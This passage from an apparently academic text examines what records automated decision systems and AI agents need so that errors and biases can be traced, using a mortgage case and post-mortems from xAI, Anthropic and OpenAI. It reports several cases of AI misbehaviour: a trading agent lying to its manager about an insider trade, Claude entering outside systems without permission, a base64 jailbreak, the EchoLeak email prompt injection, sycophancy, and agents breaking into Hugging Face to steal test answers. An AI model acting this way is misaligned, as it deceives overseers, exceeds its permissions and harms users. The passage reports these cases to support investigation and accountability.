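The two formulas cover the period from the application's arrival to the refusal. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that the records should begin earlier and end later. They call a process reviewable if its records allow others to assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole. Their model is English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A court reviewing such a decision generally examines whether officials followed a proper process, not whether the outcome was right. It checks whether they considered everything relevant and nothing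 irrelevant, relied on accurate facts, and made the decision themselves.

Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. Commissioning includes the reasons for buying the system and the contract with its supplier. The contract matters when someone disputes a decision. In Australia, an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rent subsidies, because the system was a third party's intellectual property. Our lender can get the vendor's logs only if the contract allows it, so it has to negotiate access before anything goes wrong. The decision-making stage includes what happened after the decision, such as the letter to the applicant and any other system that received the refusal.

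They think recording everything would be a mistake because it endangers privacy and gives investigators too much material to search. They propose four tests for what to record: the information should be relevant to the people who will need the account, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to its readers. They also insist on recording "what actually occurs", because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. The lender's manual may require the underwriter to read the credit report, but only a record of her session shows whether she opened it.

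The framework best covers the organisational choices that engineers forget to write down. Its weakness is that it lets the organisation decide what is relevant and proportionate to record, and an organisation that expects criticism has reason to record less.

Companies other than the lender hold part of the mortgage record. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes tracking data across company boundaries, as manufacturers track parts through a supply chain. Decision provenance is a record of the chain of inputs that led to a decision and of the effects that followed, including which organisation handled the data at each step. For the disputed car loan, the chain starts with the finance company that reported the debt and runs through the credit bureau, the vendor and the model company to the lender. An investigator can follow it backwards to find where the debt entry came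 from, or forwards to find other decisions that relied on the same entry. Ren and colleagues found forward tracing especially weak for agents that store what they have learned, because none of the designs they reviewed recorded which later decisions relied on which stored belief.

Developers can capture this information by writing code that reports chosen events, which keeps the record focused but misses anything they did not think of. The operating system can instead record every data flow it handles, which misses less but produces enormous logs and cannot follow data beyond that system. Neither method captures the underwriter's reasoning, so someone has to write that down. Singh and colleagues also see a problem of trust, because each company in the chain records facts that could later make it liable. If one company fails to record what it passed on, nobody can trace the decision from end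 to end.

### Ten questions for one decision

Neither framework specifies what a record of a single decision should contain. Brandes (2026) attempts this in *Record Sufficiency* for decisions that turn an open question into an official status, such as "refused". Organisations usually keep the material and the result, but often lose the step between them: who applied which rule to what, and within what limits. Later readers then take the status to mean more than it did.

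Brandes starts from four uses of a record. With only the record and the items it cites, a reader should be able to explain why the decision-maker assigned the status, know how far to rely on it, re-derive it, and challenge it. The record must also be true, which no automatic check of its fields can establish. Brandes derives the ten questions a record must answer by leaving out one answer at a time and seeing which of the four uses are no longer possible.

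| Question | Uses that fail without an answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound |
| 3. On what material did the decision rest? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge |
| 5. Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
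| 6. What status resulted, where, and for how long? | All four |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | Bound |
| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | Bound, challenge |
| 9. Can anyone re-derive the decision, and which parts not? | Re-derive |
| 10. Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Challenge |

The seventh question is less familiar than the others. For example, a second lender that learns of the refusal might assume that the applicant misses payments, when the first lender refused only because this loan was too large for her income. Because replay can be difficult, a record can satisfy the ninth question by identifying what nobody can repeat. If the answer to the second question is that nothing was open to judgement or dispute, a full record is unnecessary and an ordinary log is enough.

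Brandes wrote the questions with his own earlier record format in mind, and he does not claim that they are the only possible list. None of them mentions an AI system's model version, prompt or seed, so a lender has to remember to record these under the material or under re-derivation.

Brandes tried the ten questions on a format he had not designed, which comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act. The Act requires online services to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts, and online platforms also send a version of each statement to a public database. The database's format has room for full answers to four of the questions (the material, the decider, the rule and the resulting status) and partial answers to two, the first and the seventh. It has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive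 it, or how to challenge it. The last omission is less serious because the law requires the statement sent to the user to explain how to seek redress.

He then read 25 real statements from 25 platforms. Only two addressed any of the four missing questions in their free text. The format has a field for why an item broke the rule, but 18 statements gave no reason specific to the item in any free text. Many just repeated the rule or its category. One of the better statements explained that a platform had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions it did not use. Another statement had only the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts.

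A single author ran this small test on 25 statements, 23 of them from one day, out of a database of more than 4.7 billion. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent human grader. Under a stricter reading of the grading rule, 24 statements instead of 18 lacked a specific reason. The results are therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is. The finding about the format is better supported, because anyone can check the format's list of fields.

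### Why the reasons must come first

Administrative law offers the argument for recording the grounds for a decision when it is made. In the United States, courts judge a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The agency may later elaborate on its original reasons, but it may not add new ones. The Supreme Court laid down the rule in 1943, in a case against the Securities and Exchange Commission, and applied it in 2020 to the ending of a programme that protected some young immigrants from deportation. The Court said the rule keeps agencies answerable for the reasons they actually acted on and spares courts and opponents from having to respond to changing reasons.

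European Union law also requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their decisions. The Court of Justice treats a missing or inadequate statement of reasons as a defect even if the decision was lawful in substance. Cobbe and colleagues note that English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though officials must still follow a proper process.

These rules bind public bodies, and Brandes does not claim that they apply to private lenders, but the same reasoning does. Once the applicant has complained about the car loan, the lender has a motive to find a ground for refusal unrelated to that loan, such as her savings or her short time in her current job. Either might have been a good reason to refuse her, but it was not the actual reason if nobody relied on it in March.

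Language models make it more tempting to explain a decision after the fact. A lender that asks a model in September to explain a loan refusal from March will probably get a convincing answer, but that answer may come from a different version of the model that would have approved the loan.

Early reasons can also be false. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which a trading agent made an illegal insider trade and gave its manager a false reason for it. They therefore rank evidence by how independent it is of the system under review, with the system's own explanation lowest, internal logs above it, and confirmation from outside parties highest.

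### The record of the mortgage refusal

The following record, like the case, is invented. It lists answers to Brandes's ten questions, the terms of the two formulas, and evidence a reviewer could use to check each entry.

| Question | Entry | Evidence to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assertion | Vendor's system, 2 March 2026, 10:15: refuse the application for 240,000 over 25 years; risk score 71 (y) | Vendor's log |
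| 2. Why unsettled | Score is over the cut-off of 65, but policy lets an underwriter make exceptions | Lending policy |
| 3. Material | Application and payslips as submitted, and the text sent to the model (x). Credit report fetched at 10:14 by name and date of birth, showing a car loan of 410 a month (r). Model's stated reason: "high existing commitments" | Applicant's copies; credit bureau's log. The stated reason is only the model's own account |
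| 4. Decider | Named underwriter, with authority to overrule the system. Opened the model's summary at 11:02 but not the credit report; confirmed refusal at 11:06 (h) | Session log; interview |
| 5. Rule and application | Policy version 12, approved by the credit committee on 14 January: refuse at 65 or more unless savings cover six months' payments. Hers cover four | Committee minutes; bank statements |
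| 6. Status | Refused (d), for this application only; she may apply again at any time | Letter of 3 March |
| 7. Not established | That she has ever missed a payment, or could not afford a smaller loan | None needed |
| 8. Depends on | The car loan being hers; the income figures being correct | Credit bureau; employer |
| 9. Re-derivation | Cut-off and savings rule: yes. Score: only while the model company keeps the release used (m). Prompt version 17 and all settings sent are on file (c); seed not available (s). Underwriter's judgement: no | Vendor's stored request and response |
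| 10. Challenge | Factual errors or misuse of the policy: lender's review desk, where a different underwriter decides. Errors in the credit report: also the bureau | Letter of 3 March |

When the applicant objects, the reviewer can see from the third entry that the system searched by name and date of birth, without an address. The credit bureau can then check whether the car loan belongs to someone else with the same details. If it does, a condition in the eighth entry is not met, and the refusal has lost its stated basis. The fourth entry shows that the underwriter never opened the report, where she might have noticed a mismatched address. If the model company has retired the old release, nobody can find out what the applicant would have scored in March without the car loan. The lender can still assess her again with a corrected report. It should file the result as a new decision with its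 own date and leave the March record unchanged.

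## What must be recorded so that the cause of an error can be found?

Correcting the credit report would settle the mortgage applicant's complaint, but the vendor's system would still search for reports without using an address. The next applicant who shares a name and birthday with a debtor could have the same trouble.

The wrong report is the proximate cause of the refusal, meaning the cause closest to the harm. The root cause, which the vendor would have to correct to prevent more such refusals, could be the search rule or a failure to test the search on people with common names. The record of 2 March does not show which, because it describes only one run of the system, not how the vendor came to build it that way.

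The record of one decision also cannot show how often a system makes errors. In 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems without permission during security tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company's first search, through 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more. Without these transcripts, Anthropic could not have known how many cases there were.

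### Three places to look for a cause

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) offer a framework for finding the causes of incidents involving AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a bank account. They borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's slip back to working conditions, supervision and company practice. They sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

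*System factors* come from development and stay the same from one use to the next, so a single one can cause a class of incidents. They include the training data and human feedback, the training method, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation). They also include the scaffolding, the ordinary code around the model that assembles its inputs and carries out its actions.

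*Contextual factors* are specific to the occasion, such as how someone worded the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it came across. For example, a customer service agent may give good advice when it can look up a customer's orders, and generic advice when the order database is too busy to respond. In the security tests, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

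*Cognitive errors* are closest to the harm. The agent fails to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out its choice. Ezell and colleagues imagine a coding assistant adding payments to a website. It might overlook existing code that does part of the job, fail to realise that a subscription requires repeated billing, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. These labels describe observable behaviour and do not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

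An incident usually has causes of more than one kind. In the mortgage case, the model may have received two different addresses and missed the mismatch (a cognitive error). It was working from a stranger's credit report (a contextual factor), which the scaffolding had fetched without checking the address (a system factor). Each cause points to a different repair, possibly by a different company.

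The cognitive category is the easiest to misuse, because an explanation like "the model misunderstood" can just restate the failure. It becomes useful when investigators compare incidents. Some models have complied with harmful requests in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, after refusing the same requests in plain English. Models have also failed in other languages at tasks they could do in English. Together these cases suggest a general weakness with unfamiliar forms of the same content, which developers can look for in training.

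### Which information bears on which cause

Ezell and colleagues then ask what information an investigator would need to test each kind of explanation. They group it into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools.

| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Activity logs** | | | |
| System prompts, scaffolding logs | Yes | | |
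| User prompts, outside information the agent received | | Yes | |
| Model's written reasoning, responses and actions; times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **System documentation and access** | | | |
| Documentation, change logs, scaffolding code and similar material | Yes | | |
| Settings and version; access to the model (both mainly for reconstructing the incident) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Tool information** | | | |
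| Version, permitted actions, instructions, stored data, state, errors | | Yes | |

The table should also count user prompts and outside information as evidence of cognitive errors, because nobody can tell that an agent overlooked an instruction without checking that the instruction was there. The model's written reasoning is relevant to all three kinds of cause, but it is also the evidence most likely to mislead, as the experiments with hidden hints showed.

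Public information is not always enough to find the cause of an error. In 2025, researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant an email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues identified a system factor (the scaffolding did not filter out the instructions) and a contextual factor (the email). They could not tell whether the model had misclassified the hidden commands as the user's or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its outputs. To judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, the investigator would also need the change log for Copilot's defences.

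Because many of these records contain personal or commercial secrets, the framework separates what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep for investigators. The report should give the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings, links to published documentation and redacted extracts from the logs. The company should keep the full inputs and outputs of every component, and a log of the changes in each new version to training data, feedback, training methods and scaffolding. It should also record each tool's state before, during and after use, such as what was in a shopping cart. Activity logs can miss such details. For example, snapshots of an agent's browser may not show that somebody accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

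The framework takes account of attacks such as EchoLeak, but security investigators need further records. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) draw on 23 experts and propose also recording every read from and write to an agent's memory, each handover of a task, and messages between agents. An attacker can plant false memories gradually, so the log of the first one may be gone before anyone notices. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even the six months for which European law requires certain logs to be kept may be too short.

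Public collections of AI incidents rarely hold this kind of evidence. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news stories, and it attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". Ezell and colleagues point out that fuller records might show a more specific cause, such as faulty instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

### A record of the system's whole life

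Most system factors arise long before an incident, so a log that starts with a user's question misses them. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that starts with the original training data. In one of their invented cases, a tool called NoteAssist drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans for doctors. A vendor fine-tunes it on old visit notes, and a hospital group's clinical leaders approve a limited release, expecting doctors to review and edit every draft. Months later, the patient safety office notices a cluster of patients whose abnormal test results were followed up late. Many of these patients' notes began as NoteAssist drafts.

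The software may have left out recommendations, used overly general templates, or encouraged doctors to accept whatever plan it offered. The table lists what the trail would record at each stage, with examples of what the hospital could learn from it.

| Stage | What the trail records | What the hospital could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | Sources and licences of the data, filtering, dataset versions, training settings, tests behind the release | Whether the original model had seen much clinical text |
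| Choice of model | Exact version, restrictions, documents consulted, intended and excluded uses, owner | Whether the provider had excluded clinical use |
| Adaptation and testing | Fine-tuning data, origin of human feedback, prompt versions, test results and their scope, release decision and its conditions | Whether the old notes contained follow-up plans; whether anyone tested for missing ones |
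| Deployment | What was live, where and when; prompts, settings and filters; who could change or withdraw it | Whether the affected clinics shared a version or a template |
| Operation | Usage, links from outputs to later decisions, regular checks, incidents and repairs | How often doctors accepted drafts unedited; when the delays began |

Each log entry includes identifiers for the model, dataset or deployment it concerns, and the log is tamper-evident. A reviewer can find every entry about one clinic's system and compare two versions of that system, even though the vendor wrote some entries and the hospital wrote others. Model cards could support that comparison only if someone had kept the earlier card and both covered the same points. Even with the full log, the hospital would have to read patients' charts, because a late follow-up may have nothing to do with the software.

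### From records to a cause

An investigator uses documents to form hypotheses, change logs to discard most of them, and reruns to test the rest. Suppose NoteAssist's change log lists three changes: a new model version on 10 April, a shorter note template on 2 May, and an extension to more clinics on 1 June. The delays begin in the second week of May, so the June extension cannot have started them. If every clinic runs the new version but only those with the shorter template have delays, the template is the most likely cause.

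The timing and location of the errors suggest that the template caused them, but other things, such as staffing, may have changed at the same clinics. To test the template, the hospital would draft notes for the same 100 visits twice, once with each template, and keep everything else unchanged. If 4 drafts lack a necessary follow-up with the old template and 18 with the new one, the new template is very probably causing omissions. Engineers call this kind of test an ablation when it removes one part of a system. The hospital would then have to check whether doctors signed the faulty drafts without correcting them.

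The method is simplest when one change has an immediate effect. But a fault may do little harm until a later change exposes it, several changes may overlap, or two changes that are harmless separately may do damage together. Companies' accounts of their own failures, known as post-mortems, contain examples of each.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's salary. According to xAI's explanation, reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, somebody had altered Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, bypassing the company's review process. The altered prompt, xAI said, directed Grok to give a particular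 response on a political topic.

xAI could give a precise time, which suggests that it had a history of changes to the prompt. That was enough to find the proximate cause. The root cause is whatever allowed one person to change a live prompt without review, and xAI's statement did not explain it. Nor did it name the person or quote the altered text. Some of the public evidence had also gone. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that within a few hours someone had deleted many of the replies.

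xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on, and outsiders soon had reason to read them. In July Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, noted that xAI had just added a published instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The timing fitted. But xAI blamed a different change, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other code had unexpectedly brought back a set of discarded instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

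xAI ran ablations on Grok's instructions to find the harmful wording. Its statement, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), identifies three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The first is so similar to the published instruction that only a rerun, not a reading of the two, could show which caused the harm. The episode also shows that a history of the prompt file alone may omit text that other code adds to the prompt.

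### Overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September, traces the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

| Fault | Effect | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Software sent some requests to servers set up for very long texts | Worse answers from the Sonnet 4 model; 0.8% of its requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Began 5 August; repair started 4 September |
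| Wrong settings on some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| New code for choosing the next word exposed an older fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Began in late August; Anthropic withdrew the code from one model on 4 September and another on 12 September |

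Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across servers accidentally sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Undoing the change would have reduced the complaints but left the fault of 5 August in place. Anthropic had a record of its recent changes but no clear way to link users' reports to them, so it did not make the connection straight away.

Anthropic's tests also failed to detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy controls limit when engineers may read the conversations that went wrong, especially if the user has not submitted them as feedback, so it depended on examples that users chose to send. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for investigators, but logs help only if the people looking for the fault are allowed to read them. Anthropic says it will build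 tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

The compiler fault dates back to at least December 2024, when engineers noticed that the likeliest word sometimes disappeared and added a workaround. The following August, they thought they had found the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision between two parts of the calculation. They corrected it and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the likeliest words. They would have removed the workaround even with a note beside it explaining its purpose, because nobody knew about the deeper fault.

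Reruns helped less than usual because the fault appeared or disappeared depending on what the computer had done just before, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic reproduced the fault in a small program that it shared with the compiler's engineers, but never reproduced it on Sonnet 4. It withdrew the new code from that model as a precaution, though it remains uncertain whether the fault ever affected Sonnet 4.

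Seven months later Anthropic published another post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about its programming assistant. Again, three overlapping changes had affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline in quality.

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. It expected slightly poorer results from internal tests and explained its reasons to users in the product. After complaints, it reversed the change on 7 April. Finding the cause of this part of the decline required little more than reading the record of the decision.

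A change on 26 March was harder to diagnose. Engineers meant the code to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By mistake, the code went on deleting it at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had acted as it did. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made the fault hard to reproduce at first, and it took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic had a history of its code, but the engineers also needed a record of how their own setup differed from the customers'. The company now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version it sells.

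Anthropic also tested whether a better review would have caught the mistake. It had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. With this test, Anthropic moved from investigating the code to investigating the process that had approved it, and it is now giving its automated reviewers more of the surrounding code.

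The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more detail, and text between actions to 25 words or fewer. Weeks of testing before the release had shown no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place. They withdrew it on 20 April. The prompt's history had let them identify the instruction as a possible cause, but the test results recorded before the release would have suggested it was harmless.

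### When the fault is in what the model learned

Engineers can delete a line from a prompt and rerun a test the same day, but to remove an influence from training, they may have to retrain the model. OpenAI faced this difficulty in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

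OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong and changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Because that version still existed, OpenAI could be confident that the update as a whole was to blame, but it was much less sure which part of the update was responsible.

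In the relevant stage of training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added newer data, changes to memory, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company initially thought that the changes together may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

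For example, suppose the main signal takes 5 points from a flattering answer and each of three changes adds 2. The answer scores −3 with one change and −1 with two, so training still discourages flattery. With all three it scores +1, and training encourages flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal this reversal. Testing every combination of *n* changes means building 2ⁿ versions, which is 8 for three changes and 1,024 for ten. OpenAI's account reports no such test, and its wording ("may have played a part") is suitably cautious.

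OpenAI had no record of how sycophantic the model was because it did not test for sycophancy before releases, although its staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their remarks against good test scores and favourable reactions from a small group of users, and released the update. In hindsight, the testers' remarks were the most informative evidence it had. The release decision should also be recorded, because the root cause was partly a release process that let popularity outweigh a warning, and no study of the model's training would have revealed that. People outside the company had even less information, because the release notes said too little about what had changed.

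A year later OpenAI traced another learned habit much further. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models began using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI noticed this in November 2025 but did not find it alarming.

After GPT-5.4 made the habit of mentioning goblins more obvious, analysts examined which users were seeing it. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality at the time, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate for other ChatGPT responses. Its prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the difference.

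The analysts then compared stored training outputs for the same task with and without the creatures. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the goblin answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. This did not explain why goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations. Records from successive points in training showed that mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt, which is evidence that the habit had spread beyond the setting where training rewarded it. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in later training data. Such data can include earlier models' answers, so a later model can learn an earlier one's habits.

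OpenAI could trace the error this far because it had kept usage data by personality, training outputs with their scores, and the later training data. The GPT-4o account cites no comparable records. Later events also fit the explanation. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality but had started training before anyone found the cause. The evidence is strong but indirect, since OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without the suspect reward.

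### When complete records fit more than one cause

It is much harder to establish what objective a model has learned than to search for a peculiar word. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes this as a problem of identification, which means determining whether observed behaviour is compatible with only one objective. Two reward functions can produce identical outputs throughout training and still lead to very different behaviour in new conditions.

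Take a tutoring model that has learned to give either true answers or answers that its graders believe. If the graders made no mistakes during training, both aims earn the same score on every question:

R₁(*x*, *y*) = R₂(*x*, *y*) for every question *x* and answer *y* in training.

The aims lead to different answers only when a pupil asks something the graders would have got wrong. Even a perfect training log would not show which aim the model had acquired, and neither would the developer's own documents, which record what the developer meant to reward. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* suggests considering every objective that fits the evidence and calculating limits on the chance of harm across them. The developer would then have a range for the chance of harm, but would still not know which aim the model had acquired.

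New experiments can narrow the set of candidate aims, for instance by putting the model in situations where those aims would lead to different actions. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed investigations of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that investigators would rerun the models in similar situations, search the training data for similar behaviour, and try to trace the misconduct to particular training runs. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

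The break-in shows why a record of the actions alone may not be enough to find the cause. Hugging Face's analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions, and according to The Decoder, their purpose was to steal the solutions to a test. An agent looking for the test's scoring rules might have entered the same servers, but locking up the solutions would not have stopped it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days' work at OpenAI to understand how the agents had behaved. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

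## What must be recorded so that the source of a bias can be found?

Suppose the mortgage lender looks back over a year in which 1,000 people applied who could have repaid their loans. It refused 100 of them, a false-refusal rate of 10%. Splitting the figure by ethnic group changes the picture:

| Group | Creditworthy applicants | Refused | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 45 | 5% |
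| Minority | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The lender was eleven times as likely to refuse a creditworthy applicant from the minority as one from the majority. The overall rate does not show this because the majority is nine times as large.

The gap is visible only when somebody counts many decisions, because bias in this sense is a pattern across them. All 55 refusal files may be in order, each with a score above the cut-off and an underwriter's confirmation.

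Complaints cannot replace a count of outcomes by group, because people often do not know that an AI system is affecting them, as the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights points out in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Those who do know see only their own cases. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, reports that one job applicant is suing Workday, which sells software for screening applications, and alleges that it blocked him from more than 100 jobs. His rejections alone would not show how the software treats a whole group.

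To make the comparison, the lender needs to know each applicant's group, the decision, and whether the applicant was creditworthy. Creditworthiness is the hardest to establish, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It might check whether they repaid a similar loan from another lender, or ask experienced underwriters to reassess a sample without seeing the scores. The record should include the method used, since a biased estimate of creditworthiness would distort the comparison.

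The record should give counts as well as percentages. A gap this wide among 100 people is very unlikely to be chance, but if the minority had only four creditworthy applicants and the lender refused two, the 50% refusal rate would be little evidence of bias. Combining traits, as in older women from the minority, soon produces groups that small.

### Seven places to look

The gap could have arisen at several points between data collection and the underwriter's confirmation. The table lists what to check at each point. Its questions paraphrase the datasheets of Gebru and colleagues, the model cards of Mitchell and colleagues, and *Healthsheet* (2022), which adapts the datasheet for medical data and covers labelling in more detail.

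| Possible source | In the mortgage example | Record that would confirm or exclude it | Question in the published forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the data | The training data contain few minority borrowers | Counts by group in the training and test data; how the developer chose the sample | Datasheet: Is this a sample, and of what? Which subpopulations does it identify, and how are they distributed? |
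| Definition of the target | The model predicts whom past underwriters approved, not who repaid | Written definition of what the model predicts, and the alternatives considered | Datasheet: For what task did the creators make the dataset? *Healthsheet*: If the label is a proxy, which definition does it use? |
| Labelling | Some branches gave late payers more time before marking them as defaulters | Labelling rules, who applied them, and how often they agreed | *Healthsheet*: Who labelled the data, under what guidelines, and with what agreement? |
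| Features that stand in for the group | Postcode, or length of credit history | List of features; how closely each tracks group membership; results with the feature changed or removed | Model card: Which features does the model use? |
| Threshold | Many creditworthy minority applicants score just over 65 | Scores by group; false refusals at other cut-offs; reasons for choosing 65 | Model card: What are the decision thresholds? |
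| Use on a different population | The vendor tested the system on people with long credit histories | Make-up of the test data, compared with the lender's own applicants | Model card: What are the intended and out-of-scope uses? What are the evaluation data? |
| Human overrides | Underwriters make exceptions more readily for the majority | The system's recommendation and the final decision, both by group | None |

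Overrides are the quickest source of bias to check. A system might recommend refusing 55% of creditworthy applicants in both groups, which is 495 from the majority and 55 from the minority. If underwriters then made exceptions for 450 majority applicants and nobody else, the lender would end up with the same 45 and 55 refusals. Retraining the model would not close that gap. A lender that stored only its final decisions could not tell this case from one in which the model caused the gap. Datasheets and model cards describe data and models, not overrides, so this evidence has to come from the decision records.

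The threshold is also easy to test if the lender has kept the scores. If 40 of the 55 refused minority applicants scored between 65 and 69, raising the cut-off to 70 would reduce their false-refusal rate to 15%. It would also lead the lender to approve more borrowers who default, so the minutes of the credit committee should show what the committee knew about both effects when it chose 65. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) includes a template in which developers give the reasons for each threshold and any evidence for it. They must also explain any difference between the factors they consider relevant and those they evaluate, so a vendor that listed ethnicity as relevant but never tested for it would have to say why.

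Ethnicity can still influence a model that leaves it out, because a postcode can carry much of the same information. One test is to submit pairs of applications that differ only in a detail associated with one group. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus recommend such experiments in a 2020 *Nature* article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Kusner and Loftus warn that the results can understate discrimination, because few aspects of a person's background are as easy to change as a name.

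Leaving group membership out of a model can make its predictions worse for members of that group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, a 2024 study, examined a risk score that relied partly on family medical history, which was underreported to different degrees across racial groups. The version without race underestimated Black participants' risk. They made up 66.1% of the upper half of predicted risk in that version, compared with 74.4% in the version with race. An entry reading "ethnicity: not used" is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair. It is more useful to record how often each field is missing or wrong for each group.

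Some of these questions have to go to the people who made the data. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a template for people who use datasets that others created, merges the question about subpopulations with two others and asks users only for what they know. It describes deep knowledge of these matters as unlikely. Our lender, which licenses a system built on another company's model, is even further from the data.

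### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case of tracing a bias to its source is about how the target was defined. American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

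The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure showed the same pattern. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

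The software did not use race. What it predicted was each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and it did that about equally well for both groups. A score *R* is calibrated for an outcome *Y* if patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

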